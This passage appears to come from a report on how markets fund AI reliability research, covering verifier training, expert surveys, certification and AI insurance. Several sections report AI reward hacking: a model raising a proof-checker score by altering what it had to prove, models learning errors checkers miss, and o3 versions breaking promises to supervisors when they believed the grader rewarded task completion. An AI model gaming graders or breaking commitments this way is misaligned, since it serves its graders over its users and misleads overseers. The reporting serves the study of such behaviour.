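In this kind of training, a model might write eight programs for the same problem. A checker tests each one, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes rewards from such checks as less noisy than human opinions but often rare, and limited to a narrow idea of quality. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that these rewards have improved models in mathematics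 and code. It also found that a model that grades its own work tends to become too lenient.

Verification research can therefore raise capability. A better code checker helps a firm decide which code to accept, and it also helps an AI developer train a model that writes better code. In the economic models, the same tool improves both the users' technology and the core technology. This complicates the growth test, since the payoff to checking may rise with capability partly because checking produced that capability.

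Training with a checker does not guarantee a gain. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, first trained a model on examples of how to diagnose failures in AI training runs, then added training with a checker. The added training improved results by 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, too little to distinguish from chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The model tended to make the same mistake on every attempt, so there were few successes to reinforce. The study covered only one narrow task and a short training run.

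Training a model against a checker can also make the checker less informative. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the checker passes all the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. A program that passes is then 97% likely to be right. After training, 75 are right, but the model has also learned to produce errors that the checker misses, and 15 of the 25 wrong programs pass. A program that passes is now only 83% likely to be right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a complete record of the training gives no advantage in detecting the errors that a checker accepts, so somebody has to examine the work in another way to find them.

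Even a proof checker has this problem. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained with roughly 200,000 calls to a program that verifies proofs about code. Its score rose sharply and later showed signs of over-optimisation. The model could also raise its score by changing what it had to prove, so a higher score did not necessarily mean it had become better at verification.

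A model may go further and learn to aim at satisfying the grader more than at doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents saying the opposite. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a coding task.

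| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it predicted would earn a good grade. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed coding style preferences over those of users, although the strength of the trend varied by task. OpenAI did not sell these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. But a model that puts its grader's preferences ahead of its users' could pass every test a buyer sees and still serve the buyer badly when its work isn't graded. Users would benefit from research that prevents this, but they cannot easily tell whether a developer has done it.

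### What experts and companies work on

Specialists give high priority to research that the retailer would never buy. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 researchers rated areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated importance by whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings.

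| Area | Score (maximum 25) | People who rated its importance |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 19.13 | 4 |

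One more rater could have changed the order of this list. Most of the people invited had written papers in the areas being rated, and they rated only areas they knew, so they may have favoured their own work. The survey's definition of importance also leaves out ordinary errors unless they add up to a disaster. The survey is better evidence that specialists see useful work to fund than that their ranking is right. All but one of the 53 raters rated at least one area highly on both scales. Eight areas came out as important but too hard for $10 million, including parts of interpretability and the protection of model weights from theft.

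Companies' published research has a different gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as errors in medicine and finance, hallucinations, persuasion and misinformation.

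Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies how its product fails in hospitals may lose sales or produce evidence for someone suing it. That is plausible, but the figure was only 6% for universities, which have no product to protect. Universities do lack data on how people use the products, because companies don't share it. The percentages also come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and they miss any work that companies don't publish.

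Companies publish little research on medical errors, although hospitals would gain directly from it. This may mean that markets don't fund all the research users want. Or companies may be doing the work privately, because a fix for one product is worth more if rivals cannot copy it. In that case the market does fund the research, but other developers and their customers don't benefit.

### Certificates and insurance

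Buyers pay for reliability only if they can recognise it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is a market for lemons, in which a careful developer cannot charge more because buyers cannot tell its claims from a careless developer's. It cites a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing a system's faults also reveals them to competitors and lawyers, which gives companies a reason to stay silent. The paper proposes independent certification based on results in actual use.

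The methods for this are still young. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which outside assessors interview everyone from managers to affected members of the public, and examine both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. The researchers tried it on a tool that labels business documents and one that helps to allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system, but nobody has yet shown that an assessment leads to wider use. In most experiments, labels did little to change what individuals did, so certificates will probably matter more if firms or insurers require them.

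Some investors are betting that insurers will pay for reliability research. AIUC, which combines a standard for AI agents with insurance, has raised $40 million on the premise that trust limits adoption more than capability does (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Harbor, a smaller competitor, has raised $10 million (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*). In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

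Much of the industry is moving the other way. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most clients have not checked. Many other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

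Insurers have an understandable reason for caution, which is that one AI fault can cause losses at many firms at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000 through an AI error. The expected loss is €1 million in total. If the errors are independent, the total will almost never exceed €2 million. But if all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing €100 million. Early fire insurers worried less about this because a fire usually destroys one building, although a fire that spread through a city could ruin them too.

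Exclusions also remove a source of research funding. A testing method that halves the risk would save an insurer covering these firms €500,000 a year, so the insurer might pay to develop one, as American fire insurers did for electrical equipment. If the insurer excludes AI, the method saves it nothing, and each firm would save only €500 a year.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build a market in which insurance is "an accelerator, not a brake". Insurers' retreat from AI has not stopped adoption so far, since the share of American businesses using AI rose during the same year, but it may still affect how much work those businesses hand over to AI. Even in a healthy insurance market, tail risk would remain largely unfunded, because no ordinary policy would cover a disaster large enough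 to bankrupt the insurer.

### What markets leave out

Governments pay for some of the rest by employing testers, such as those who examined Fable 5's safeguards, and by funding research. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million, part of it from companies and charities. That is roughly enough to support two of the 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey at the scale they asked about.

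Markets seem to favour research that helps users or makes a sale possible, although counts of papers and funding rounds are only a rough guide to spending. Markets also underfund some of this research. In Tsoy's analysis, a model provider collects too little shared safety data even though every customer benefits from it. On the other hand, OpenAI took part in the study of reward-seeking, although no customer had ordered it and it made OpenAI's own training look worse. Companies may do such work out of concern, to protect their reputation or because they expect regulation, but any of these reasons can weaken when money is short.

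Regulation can change who pays for reliability research. If regulators required a test for deception before release, developers would have to fund it, as Anthropic funded the classifiers it needed to sell Fable 5. Developers would also have a reason to choose the easiest test the rule allowed, and existing tests can be weak. On R-Judge, for example, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five real models.
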